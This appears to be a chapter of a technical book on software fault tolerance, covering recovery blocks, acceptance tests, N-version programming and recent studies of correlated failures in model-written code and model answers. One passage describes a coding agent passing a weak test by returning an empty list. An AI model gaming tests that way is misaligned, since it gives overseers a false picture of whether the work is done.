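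The same arithmetic can be used to compare a test with a second program. An agent that compares two programs and stops when they differ accepts at most a share *r* of the first program's wrong results, while a test lets through a share 1 − *c*. Here both shares are 30 percent, so the test and the second program are equally good at catching mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's launch interceptor experiment, a second version caught about 98 percent of an average version's failures, even though failures were far from independent. An acceptance test for that problem would have needed to catch about 98 percent of failures to match it.

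### Accurate tests and independent tests

Melliar-Smith extended the calculation to recovery blocks nested inside one another. Let *f* now be the small probability that a section of code makes an error, and *g* the probability that a test misses one. Each alternate contains its own code and *M* inner recovery blocks, except at the deepest level. If *E* is the probability that a wrong result leaves a block and *E*′ the same probability for each inner block, then approximately

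*E* = *g*(*f* + *ME*′).

Applying this from the innermost level outwards gives *E* = *gf*(1 + *gM* + (*gM*)² + …), with one term for each level. Without tests, the probability would be *f*(1 + *M* + *M*² + …). With three levels and three inner blocks in each, the unprotected program has an error probability of 13*f*. Tests that miss 30 percent of errors reduce that to 0.81*f*, and tests that miss 10 percent reduce it to 0.14*f*. Cutting the miss rate to a third thus cuts the program's error probability almost sixfold, because an error deep inside has to pass several tests to reach the output.

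The number of alternates does not appear in this result. As long as there are at least two methods, adding more has a negligible effect on undetected errors. Melliar-Smith concluded that the system's reliability depends largely on the quality of the tests, and doubted that checking only for "acceptability" would be enough for software that must be very reliable.

The calculation assumes that each method fails independently of the others and of the test. Melliar-Smith called this unrealistic and considered an extreme alternative in which faults are either random coding slips, which are independent of everything else, or systematic design errors, which affect every alternate, every acceptance test and all earlier checking. Recovery blocks would then give no protection against the design errors.

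Recovery blocks therefore help hastily written software most. Suppose a newly written program is wrong on 1 percent of inputs because of coding slips and on 0.1 percent because of design errors. A recovery block whose test catches nine tenths of the slips but none of the design errors cuts the total more than fivefold, from 1.1 to 0.2 percent. If careful testing first removes 99 percent of the slips but only half of the design errors, the program starts at 0.06 percent, and the same recovery block reduces that only to 0.051 percent. Melliar-Smith judged that recovery blocks alone could not provide the reliability required for flight control, where exhaustive checking has already removed the mistakes they are good at catching.

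A test can share a program's mistake in ordinary ways. One common form of acceptance test works backwards from the output to see whether it leads to the original input. If the invoice agent converts $11,234 back into euros at the same rate it used before, 1.1234, it gets the original €10,000, and this would happen whether or not the rate was correct. The test would catch a multiplication error but not a wrong exchange rate.

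A mistake in the specification is worse, because the test enforces it. If the specification calls for the previous working day's rate when the contract calls for the next one, a test written from the specification will accept the December rate and reject the correct rate from any alternate that returns it.

### The Newcastle experiment

*Software Fault Tolerance* (Anderson, Barrett and colleagues, 1985) reports a test of recovery blocks on a realistic system. Randell's colleagues at Newcastle built a simulated naval command and control system and found that recovery blocks made it substantially more reliable. According to Simcox, an operator used a radar display to direct helicopters against a hostile submarine, with data from simulated radar, sonar and navigation equipment, and the software had about 8,000 lines of code and 14 activities running at once. Because the activities ran at the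 same time, the system needed the coordinated form of recovery. The team built special hardware to save and restore the state quickly.

The experiment had three phases of 60 runs each. The team measured the share of potential failures from which the system recovered:

| Phase | What was different | Failures averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First version of the recovery software | 68% |
| 2 | Same application, corrected recovery software | 53% |
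| 3 | Inexperienced programmers wrote some of the alternates | 81% |

The average is about 67 percent, or 72 percent excluding failures caused by faults in the recovery mechanism. The average time between failures rose from 0.31 to 0.74 hours, a factor of 2.4. The phases differ too much for the average to be a reliable forecast for other systems. Phase 2 did worse than phase 1 despite its better recovery software. Many activities ran at once, so the team could not repeat a run exactly to find out why.

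A system that fails every three quarters of an hour is also far less reliable than aircraft software. The researchers thought the times between failures were unrepresentatively short because they ran the simulation in a fast mode that skipped quiet periods. But by Melliar-Smith's argument, one would expect recovery blocks to do well in an unreliable program, and a mature system might gain less from them.

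The tests and alternates added an estimated 60 percent to the application software, less than a second complete program would have added. The system also needed 35 percent more memory and 40 percent more running time. A later design study for the tracking system at London's air traffic control center put the extra application code at about 40 percent. Both software figures depend on how many alternates the designers include and how elaborate the tests are.

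### Checks written by 24 programmers

The Newcastle figures reflect the combined quality of the tests, the alternates and the recovery mechanism. Nancy Leveson, Stephen Cha, John Knight and Timothy Shimeall studied such tests on their own in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990). Twenty-four programmers wrote checks for the launch interceptor programs. Each first worked from the specification alone, then added checks to the code of an existing program.

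Simcox describes an early account of the work, in which eight of the 27 programs went to three students each, who had a week to add their checks. Many of the checks recalculated a value with a different algorithm. Others worked backwards from an output, tested whether a data structure was intact, or checked that a number was within its proper range. The researchers then ran the programs on 200 random inputs.

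The students found just over half of the 26 known faults. Checks written from the specification accounted for about 20 percent of the detections and checks based on the code for about 40 percent. The remaining 40 percent came from the students' reading of the code while they decided where to put the checks. The checks themselves therefore covered fewer faults than the total suggests, and a running system cannot reread the code for each result. Some students were far better at finding faults than others. Some checks that could have caught an error missed it because the students had put them in the wrong place.

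The students also found six previously unknown faults. Leveson and colleagues reported that voting among 28 versions on a million inputs had missed faults that the checks revealed. They explained that a check inside a program can examine intermediate values, whereas a voter compares only final outputs, and in this problem a wrong intermediate value often leaves the final output unchanged. However, the students missed nearly half of the faults already known from comparing outputs.

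Many checks reported errors that did not exist. A recovery block would have responded to each false alarm by discarding a correct result and running an alternate. Writing a check is programming, and people make mistakes in it about as often as in other code.

*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis from the University of California at Irvine, compared a wider range of techniques, including voting, run-time checks, testing, code reading and automatic code analysis, on another set of separately written programs. Most of the faults were found by just one technique each. The thesis concluded that voting among untested programs may improve reliability too little for serious use, so it can't replace testing.

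If different techniques find different faults, it makes sense to combine them, but the order matters. In the consensus recovery block, which Simcox describes, all versions run and a voter checks their outputs for agreement. An acceptance test examines the outputs one by one only if the voter finds no agreement. If two exchange-rate services both returned the December figure, they would pass the vote, and the test that compares dates would never run. Testing each result before the vote takes more work but avoids this problem.

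### Trying again with a changed input

A recovery block needs at least two methods. Paul Ammann and John Knight proposed a variant, the *retry block*, that needs only one. If the result fails the acceptance test, the system runs the same program again on a slightly different input that means the same thing. Ammann and Knight reasoned that many faults affect only special cases, so a small change to the input may avoid them. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) presents their study.

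They tried it on seven known faults in the launch interceptor programs. These programs take radar positions as input, and real radar has limited precision, so moving each point by a tiny distance gives an input that is just as valid. Ammann and Knight moved every point to a random place on a small circle around its original position. The coordinates ran from −40 to 40, and the circles had a radius of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The table shows what share of each fault's failures remained:

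| Fault | Radius 0.001, one retry | Radius 0.1, one retry | Radius 0.1, three retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, 6.3, 8.1 and 8.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7.1 | 92% | 26% | 3% |
| 9.1 | 99% | 39% | 7% |
| 6.2 | 100% | 87% | 75% |

One retry eliminated the effects of four faults, but three retries barely reduced the effects of another. The difference comes from the shape of each fault's failure region, Ammann and Knight's term for the set of inputs on which the fault makes the program fail. To map two of these regions, they needed a grid spacing of 0.2 for one and a millionth for the other. Neither region contained any working inputs, so a retry succeeds only if it changes the input enough to leave the region.

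Successive retries are not independent either. Let *Q* be the probability that a changed version of a failing input also fails. *Q* varies because some failing inputs lie deep inside a failure region and others lie near its edge. With *n* retries, the failure probability is *p* × E[*Q*ⁿ], where *p* is the probability of failure without retries. This is at least *p* × (E[*Q*])ⁿ, the value for independent retries, for the same reason that Eckhardt and Lee's programs fail together more often than independence predicts. For fault 7.1, one retry leaves 26 percent of failures, so three independent retries would leave 1.8 percent, but the measured figure was 3 percent.

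These results assume a perfect acceptance test. An imperfect test may pass a wrong result on either attempt, and if it does so on the first, the system does not retry.

The method also requires a change that preserves the meaning of the input. The invoice agent can't request the rate for 2 January instead of 1 January unless the contract makes the two equivalent. It could split the invoice into two of €5,000 and add the results, but the requested date would be no further from the closing day. A useful change has to alter whatever triggers the fault, and the designer can only guess what that is before the fault is known.

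### Generating answers until one passes

Language models make alternates easy to produce. A model asked twice for the same program will usually write two different ones, so a system can generate a program, test it and try again until one passes. This is a recovery block with many alternates, and it depends on the acceptance test even more than Randell's version did.

Suppose each attempt is right with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the test accepts every right answer and catches a share *c* of wrong ones. If the system keeps trying until something passes, the answer it ends up with is right with probability

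*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)).

The formula does not include the number of attempts, so more computing cannot raise the result. For a model that is right on 20 percent of attempts, with a test that catches 90 percent of wrong answers, the formula gives 71 percent. With that test, the system can never match a model that is right 80 percent of the time on its first attempt. Raising the test's coverage to 99 percent would lift the result to 96 percent.

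In practice some tasks are harder than others, which makes matters worse. Suppose the model is right on 40 percent of attempts at half the tasks and never right on the other half, so that it still averages 20 percent. With the same 90 percent coverage, the outcomes are as follows:

| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer accepted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
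| 3 | 36.6% | 19.0% | 44.3% |
| 5 | 41.5% | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 43.5% | 50.4% | 6.1% |

Raising the limit from 5 attempts to 20 adds 2 points of right answers and 24 points of wrong ones. After 5 attempts, the system has solved nearly every task it can solve, so most of the extra attempts go to impossible tasks, where only a wrong answer can pass the test. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit in this example is 3 attempts.

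Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) and tested it on two collections of short programming exercises with incomplete tests. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of attempts could bring them up to the first-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong model. When wrong programs counted against the score, the best number of attempts could be below ten. Models newer than those in the study would have different success rates, but the ceiling on accuracy follows from the arithmetic and applies to any generator with an imperfect test.

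Coding agents also depart from Randell's design by using information from the failed attempt. In a recovery block, the alternate receives no evidence of the earlier failure, whereas a coding agent usually reads the failed test's message and revises its program. This can help a great deal because the message often points to the mistake, but it also makes the next program depend on the test. For example, if the test checks only whether numbers are in order, the agent can pass it by returning an empty list. Tests that the agent never sees can show whether it has solved the task or merely satisfied the visible tests.

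### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas a test covers only the inputs it tries. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a precise statement, for instance that a sorting program always returns its input in order, and a proof of that statement. A small checking program then verifies every step. The checker's coverage *c* is practically 1, since a wrong proof does not pass. The formula for repeated attempts then gives 100 percent, and further attempts only turn missing answers into right ones. Even thousands of failed attempts do not make the accepted proof less trustworthy.

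The checker confirms only that the program satisfies the statement that was proved. If that statement requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same numbers as the input, it can be proved for a program that always returns an empty list. The weak sorting test has the same flaw, but a proof looks far more authoritative. When a model writes both the statement and the proof, a person or a separate process still has to confirm that the statement is the one intended.

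Melliar-Smith listed the assumptions behind a program proof: the specification is correct, the description of the program's environment is correct, the programming language and the computer behave as described, and the proof itself is sound. Modern proof checkers largely take care of the last assumption, but the others remain. Testing and recovery blocks also assume that the specification is correct.

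For the invoice, one could prove that the service always returns the latest rate published on or before the requested date. The proof would be valid, but the rate would still be wrong under a contract that requires the next published rate. The proof would also not cover the program's data. If the service had taken its figures from one of the ECB's faulty PDF files, it would have returned the wrong number even with a valid proof of the program.

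## Programs written by language models

The main practical obstacle to N-version programming was always that every extra version needed its own team. Language models can write extra versions for almost nothing, but how useful those versions are depends on how often they fail on the same inputs. In June 2026, Ron and colleagues measured this by repeating Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students.

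### The launch interceptor problem again

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that lets the model use tools and correct its own work. Ron and colleagues ran 23 models in five harnesses: Claude Code with five Claude models up to Opus 4.6, Codex with five OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini harness with five models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Cursor with Composer 2 and 2.5, and OpenCode with six Qwen and Gemma models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

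Each combination wrote the launch interceptor program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 programs. The agents received the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing decimal numbers. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Twelve of the other 21 never produced the required file, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer.

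The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. Individually, they did better than the students' programs from 1986. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, compared with six of the students' 27, and the average was 387 failures per million inputs, compared with 702. One Python program failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined.

Their failures overlapped far more than chance would explain:

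| Programs | Number | Inputs that defeated two or more | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 429 | 115 |
| Python | 18 | 419 | 24 |
| Rust | 17 | 419 | 4.9 |
| Pascal | 13 | 419 | 2.7 |

The observed count for all 48 programs is 29.2 standard deviations above the prediction. Shape of Code gives slightly higher counts for the separate languages, between 424 and 426, but these do not change the conclusion.

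The excess looks mildest in the top row mostly because the one bad program inflates the number of coincident failures expected by chance. Without that program, we would expect about 31 coincident failures if the programs failed independently, and the observed number would still be 429. Ron and colleagues instead attribute the milder excess to the greater variety of the full set.

### The wrong circle

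The repeated 419 in the table points to a single mistake. Two of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three chosen points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should check this by computing the smallest circle that encloses all three points, but many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three.

The smallest circle enclosing three points passes through all of them if they form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. If one angle is larger than that, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circle through all three points is larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 around the origin contains the points (−5, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1), but the circle through them has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't.

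The distribution of the failures can be inferred from the published totals. Eighteen of the 48 programs contain the circle fault and fail on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of these fail on nothing else. Two further programs fail together on 10 other inputs, and one fails alone on about 430. This reconstruction reproduces both the 429 coincident failures and the 121 pairs of programs that Ron and colleagues found to fail on exactly the same inputs.

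In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, those 419 inputs had a difficulty of 18/48, or 0.375, and nearly all other inputs were easy. A program with the fault had only about an 8 percent chance of failing at least one of its 200 acceptance tests.

Using different programming languages helped little. By the same inference, 8 of the 17 Rust programs, 5 of the 13 Pascal programs and 5 of the 18 Python programs had the fault. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 63 percent of same-language pairs and 55 percent of different-language pairs. The figures were 65 percent for pairs from the same harness and 55 percent for pairs from different harnesses.

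Codex was the exception, because none of its 11 admitted programs ever failed. Three programs from Codex alone would have done at least as well as any mixture. Nobody could have known this from the acceptance tests, since all 48 programs had passed them.

### Where the gain from voting came from

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

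The reconstruction shows what lies behind the average. A vote goes wrong on the 419 inputs if at least two of the three programs contain the circle fault. With 18 such programs and 30 others, the number of groups like this is

C(18, 2) × 30 + C(18, 3) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406.

Each fails 419 times, so these groups alone contribute 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96 failures to the average. The reported average is 130.99. Splitting the failures by cause gives the following, again by inference:

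| Cause | One program, failures per million | Three voting, failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| Circle fault | 157.1 | 130.96 |
| Other faults in the worst program | 209.4 | 0 |
| Everything else | 20.9 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387.4 | 131.0 |

Voting removed almost all failures except those from the shared fault, which it reduced by only a sixth. More than four fifths of the overall reduction came from outvoting one bad program. That program failed on about one input in 96, so it was lucky to pass 200 tests, and a thousand tests would almost certainly have exposed it. Without that program, the average single program would fail 173 times and the average group 123 times, so voting would reduce failures by a factor of only 1.4.

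If all 48 programs had failed independently, voting would have left about 0.3 failures per million, a more than thousandfold improvement. The actual improvement was threefold, compared with 19-fold in the 1986 data, even though the new programs were individually better. This pattern is to be expected when careful work has removed most errors unique to single programs but left one misunderstanding that many programs share.

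Adding programs to the vote would reduce failures slowly. The average would be about 111 failures with five programs and zero with all 48, because fewer than half of the 48 have the fault. A pair of programs that stops when the two disagree would return at most 57 wrong answers per million inputs, fewer than half as many as a vote among three, but it would stop about 660 times.

Some code-generation methods sample many programs and choose the largest set that behaves alike. *UCoder* (2025) justifies this by arguing that correct programs all give the same output, while incorrect ones fail in different ways. Here the incorrect programs failed on the same inputs. Choosing the largest set would still have worked, because 30 programs were free of the fault and 18 had it, but it would have failed if those numbers had been reversed.

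### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

One specification with one dominant fault is not enough to show what is typical. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), published the following month, used 224 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty, chosen so that the programs would fail often enough to compare but not all the time.

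The study's twelve models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-OSS-120b, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and six smaller models from the Qwen, DeepSeek-Coder, Gemma and Ministral families. Most are weaker than the best models in the launch interceptor experiment. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language (Python, C++, Java, C or Rust) and prompt. One prompt gave only the task, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. Programs had to pass three basic tests to stay in the study, and about 41 percent did not.

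Nogueira and colleagues measured dependence by comparing programs in pairs. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. The score is the actual number of shared failures minus this average, divided by the standard deviation under independence. Suppose each program fails 4 of 10 tests. The expected overlap is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so if both fail the same 4 tests, the score is (4 − 1.6)/0.8 = 3.

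The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. About two thirds of pairs overlapped significantly on ordinary tests and 72 percent on edge cases. The two averages are not directly comparable because the maximum score depends on the number of tests, *T*. Two programs with identical failures always score √(*T* − 1), which is 3 for the ten ordinary tests per problem and about 4.4 for the 21 or so edge cases. As a fraction of that maximum, the average score rises only from roughly 0.68 to 0.77.

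For voting, a group counted as correct on a problem only if a majority of its programs passed each of the tests. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The starting figure is hard to square with the counts of programs, since only about 68 percent of those that passed the basic tests were fully correct. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have gained if failures were independent, and what share of that gain the groups achieved:

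| What the three programs had in common | Share of possible gain if the same | Share if different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models therefore matters most, though it also matters which models are combined, and rewording the prompt makes almost no difference. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least overlap, achieved 59 percent of the possible gain in groups of three. One pair of weak models did worse in groups of five than the models did alone. No combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

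Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared the underlying fault of using overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. In another problem, many programs repeated a step *K* times where a direct calculation would have worked, and all of them timed out on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that timed out, and the strongest models wrote none.

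Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because stronger models avoided the simple errors that many weaker ones make. But several programs written by the same strong model tended to fail together, especially on edge cases. Replacing three mediocre models with three copies of a strong one may therefore make failures rarer, but voting would remove a smaller share of those that remain.

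### Large pools of model-written programs

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, July 2026) instead follows van der Meulen and Revilla's approach. It compares 19,070 programs written by people with about 40,500 written by language models for three problems from the same contest website, including the number-sequence problem.

Almeida and colleagues used 14 models. Five were commercial (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1-codex-mini), and nine were open-weight models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Falcon families. They varied the programming language (C, C++, Java or Pascal) and, where the model supported it, the temperature, which controls how random the output is. They measured the gain from a second program in a one-out-of-two system but did not test voting.

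For the number-sequence problem, they report a gain of about 11,500 for model-written programs and 1,900 for human ones, after removing the less reliable programs until the average failure probability was one in ten million. The program counts suggest that the larger figure is weak evidence of diversity. The model-written pool contained 11,503 programs that passed every test. Suppose the filtering left those and one imperfect program, which fails on a share *s* of inputs. With *N* programs in the pool, a random program fails with probability *s*/*N*. Two random draws fail together only if both pick the imperfect program and it fails, which has probability *s*/*N*². The gain is the ratio of these two probabilities, which is *N*, or 11,504.

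The same thing happens elsewhere in the results. The C++ pool for this problem had 3,848 perfect programs and a reported gain of 3,850, and the pool for a problem about factorials had 1,205 and a gain of 1,206. Generating twice as many perfect programs would double such figures without making any two faulty programs more different. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining fault can inflate the gain at this extreme. The warning also applies to their largest figures for mixing languages, such as a gain of 44,378 from pairing C++ with Java. By contrast, language had a small effect in the other two experiments.

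Their comparison of individual tests is more informative. In the number-sequence problem, 3,725 of the 5,000 tests each caused failures in more than a fifth of the human programs and more than a fifth of those by open-weight models. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 tests, and many of van der Meulen and Revilla's programmers overlooked this case. About 43 percent of human programs failed on these tests, but only about 2.5 percent of programs by commercial models did. The weaker models thus shared the most common human mistake, which the stronger ones mostly avoided.

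In the factorial problem, the human programs did better this time. They did well on most of the tests, while more than a fifth of the commercial models' programs failed on each of 98 of the 99 tests. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models failed to produce the exact output format.

People and models find different inputs hard, so a mixed pair, with one program written by a person and one by a model, can fail on fewer of the same inputs than two programs of either kind. In a divisibility problem, at an average failure probability of one in 100,000, mixed pairs had a gain of 407, compared with 212 for two human programs and 119 for two model-written ones. The human programs date from before language models were in common use. Campos (2026), a co-author of both July studies, asked in the talk *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs* how many purely human solutions people still write.

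In the divisibility problem, pairs of programs written at the highest temperature had the largest gain, 4.7 times, but the number of usable programs fell by almost half, from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest.

### Starting from an existing program

An earlier design avoids the question of shared misunderstandings by treating an existing program as correct. In *Galápagos*, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rewrite 30 small C functions from widely used libraries, ten times each in C and ten times in Go. An automatic checker then tried to prove that each variant always gives the same result as the original. Of 600 variants, 455 passed the project's own tests, but the checker could prove only 170 equivalent. Some of the rest were wrong, and some used instructions the checker could not handle.

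Galápagos combines the proven variants with the original and stops the program unless they all return the same result. It is meant to catch bugs in the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. In each of three tests with known compiler bugs, the compiler mistranslated the original function but none of the variants, so the combined program stopped instead of returning a wrong number. Running time about doubles with two versions and grows with each one added.

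This design could not detect a mistake in the original function, because the checker would reject any variant that corrected it. The proofs therefore make the original program a common cause of failure.

The same thing can happen without any proof, when a model sees the existing program before writing a check on it. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a count of the objects that one satellite catalogue lists as in orbit and another lists as gone. A Python program and a set of database queries both gave 932, but the best later estimate was 220. Both the program and the queries took their definitions from the same file, which treated every unlisted status code, including "docked" and "exploded", as meaning still in orbit.

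Rovai then showed the faulty code to Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked each for a second way to calculate the number. Some requests called for an independent method, and some forbade reusing the existing code. Of the 75 resulting programs, 72 returned 932. Thirty of the requests included the catalogue's definitions of the status codes, and 29 of those still produced 932. One program included a correct comment that an exploded object continues as debris, but counted such objects the same way as the original code. Only one of the 75 programs would have exposed the mistake, because it stopped and listed the codes that nobody had classified.

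This experiment used a single task and models from one company, and the models could not look anything up. But Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the other experiments, so the weakness is not limited to older models.

### The specification or the model

These experiments do not settle why model-written programs fail together. Ron and colleagues largely blame the specification, concluding that the faults repeatedly trace back to a small set of weaknesses in it. Their analysis only partly supports this. They found an ambiguity in two conditions about angles, where two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when the program compares rounded numbers. Two Gemini 3.1 Pro programs used the other reading, and they are probably the pair that failed together on 10 inputs. The circle fault accounts for the remaining 419 coincident failures. It is a mistake in geometry,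 and 30 programs got the same conditions right from the same text. A clearer specification that mentioned flat triangles, for example, might have prevented the mistake, but the text was difficult rather than ambiguous.

The contest problems are further evidence against ambiguity as the main cause of overlapping failures. Nogueira and colleagues chose them because each has a precise specification and a single correct behavior, and failures still overlapped heavily. They attribute the overlap to similar patterns of reasoning. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models inherited common biases from training on much the same public code. Neither group tested its explanation by changing what a model had learned.

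A model can also repeat its misunderstanding of a problem in an acceptance test that it writes separately from the program. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example in which a model wrote a program and, independently, a condition meant to hold for any correct output. The condition used the same mistaken method as the program, so it accepted the program.

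Safety engineers discussed the problem on a mailing list in June 2026. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, recalled that people who learned programming in similar ways make the same oversights, and suggested that different language models may have a similar weakness. Another contributor argued that models trained on human code must also have learned its common defects. Derek Jones replied that Chinese and American models learn from different texts, and that combining them would reduce the overlap. The contest results partly support both sides, since mixing models helped but captured less than half of the possible gain.

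It is hard to tell whether the models or the task description caused the shared faults, because all the models in each experiment worked from the same description. A fair test would give the same models several independently written descriptions of one problem. If the circle fault appeared just as often with every description, the models would be the cause. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect a shared specification of causing common mistakes, but that no published study was known to have tested the idea.

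## Shared mistakes when language models answer or judge

Multiple-choice tests cover thousands of questions, whereas the experiments on model-written programs covered a few hundred tasks at most. Public leaderboards record how hundreds of models answered each question, and the multiple-choice format makes it easy to check whether two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer.

### Three measures of shared error

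Studies of correlated errors in language models report at least three different quantities:

- The *joint error rate* is the share of questions that both models get wrong.
- The *same-answer rate* is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.
- The *excess over chance* is how far either rate exceeds what independent models of the same accuracy would produce. For the same-answer rate, chance also depends on the number of options. Two models that pick at random among three wrong options coincide a third of the time.

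Raw agreement, the share of all questions on which two models give the same answer, is a poor substitute for any of these. Suppose two pairs of models each answer 100 four-option questions. In pair A, each model is right on 90 questions, and the two make their mistakes independently. In pair B, each model is right on only 50, the two mostly miss the same questions, and they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

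| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 40 |
| Exactly one right | 18 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 40 |
| Both wrong if independent | 1 | 25 |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 33% | 100% |
| Raw agreement | 81.3% | 80% |

Pair A agrees slightly more often, although its members share no mistakes beyond chance. The adjustment that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) propose in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* removes this effect. For two models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and questions with *k* options, the agreement expected by chance is

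*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1),

and the adjusted agreement is (observed − expected)/(1 − expected). This gives 0 for pair A and 0.70 for pair B. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

Many studies instead record each answer as right or wrong and correlate the two models' errors. The correlation is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that miss exactly the same questions, even if their wrong answers differ. Two models can therefore have a correlation of 1 but never choose the same wrong option, and comparing their answers would then expose every mistake. With only two options, as when a judge picks the better of two responses, models that are both wrong always agree.

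### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement, covering more than 350 models. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Chance agreement is lower there because most questions have ten options. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

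Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. The same-answer rate also rose with accuracy. In the regressions, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average have a same-answer rate 13.5 points higher than two models of average accuracy on Helm, and 5 points higher on Hugging Face.

The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but they rarely are. A good exam question has a wrong option that attracts anyone who half knows the subject, so some of the excess agreement comes from the questions and would probably appear among human candidates too. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, difficulty varies between inputs. A tempting option harms a vote as much as a shared tendency from training does, but replacing one model with another is less likely to help.

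Errors in the answer key can also look like shared mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong for 2 percent of questions. It then accounts for about 6 percent of the recorded errors of a model that truly misses 30 percent of questions, but about 40 percent for a model that truly misses 3 percent. Two excellent models would therefore seem to share many mistakes on questions they both answered correctly.

Neither hard questions nor wrong reference answers seem to account for most of the overlap. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that adjusted agreement rose with accuracy but was only slightly higher on harder questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate rough quantities, and an audit flagged 5.5 percent of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing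 the flagged answers changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3 percent.

In that estimation test, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and those of repeated answers from one model 0.91. A standard formula converts an average correlation *ρ* among *n* answers into an effective number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Thirty answers from one model are then worth about 1.1 independent answers. The effective number stays below 1.7 for models with a correlation of 0.59, no matter how many are added.

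Errors by different companies' models overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research had reported 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, though on different questions.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

When models share errors, a vote among them can settle on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark published by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues in October 2026, tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions without web access. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This figure averages over questions, so it isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60 percent, which averages over pairs of models.

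A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, well above the average model's 0.746 but below each of the best four. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. If the 15 had failed independently, the vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time, and all 15 would have been right on about 3 questions. They were actually all right on 95 questions and all wrong on 5.

At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group knows the answer, but that no unsupervised way of combining the models' answers recovers it. The figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include a right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

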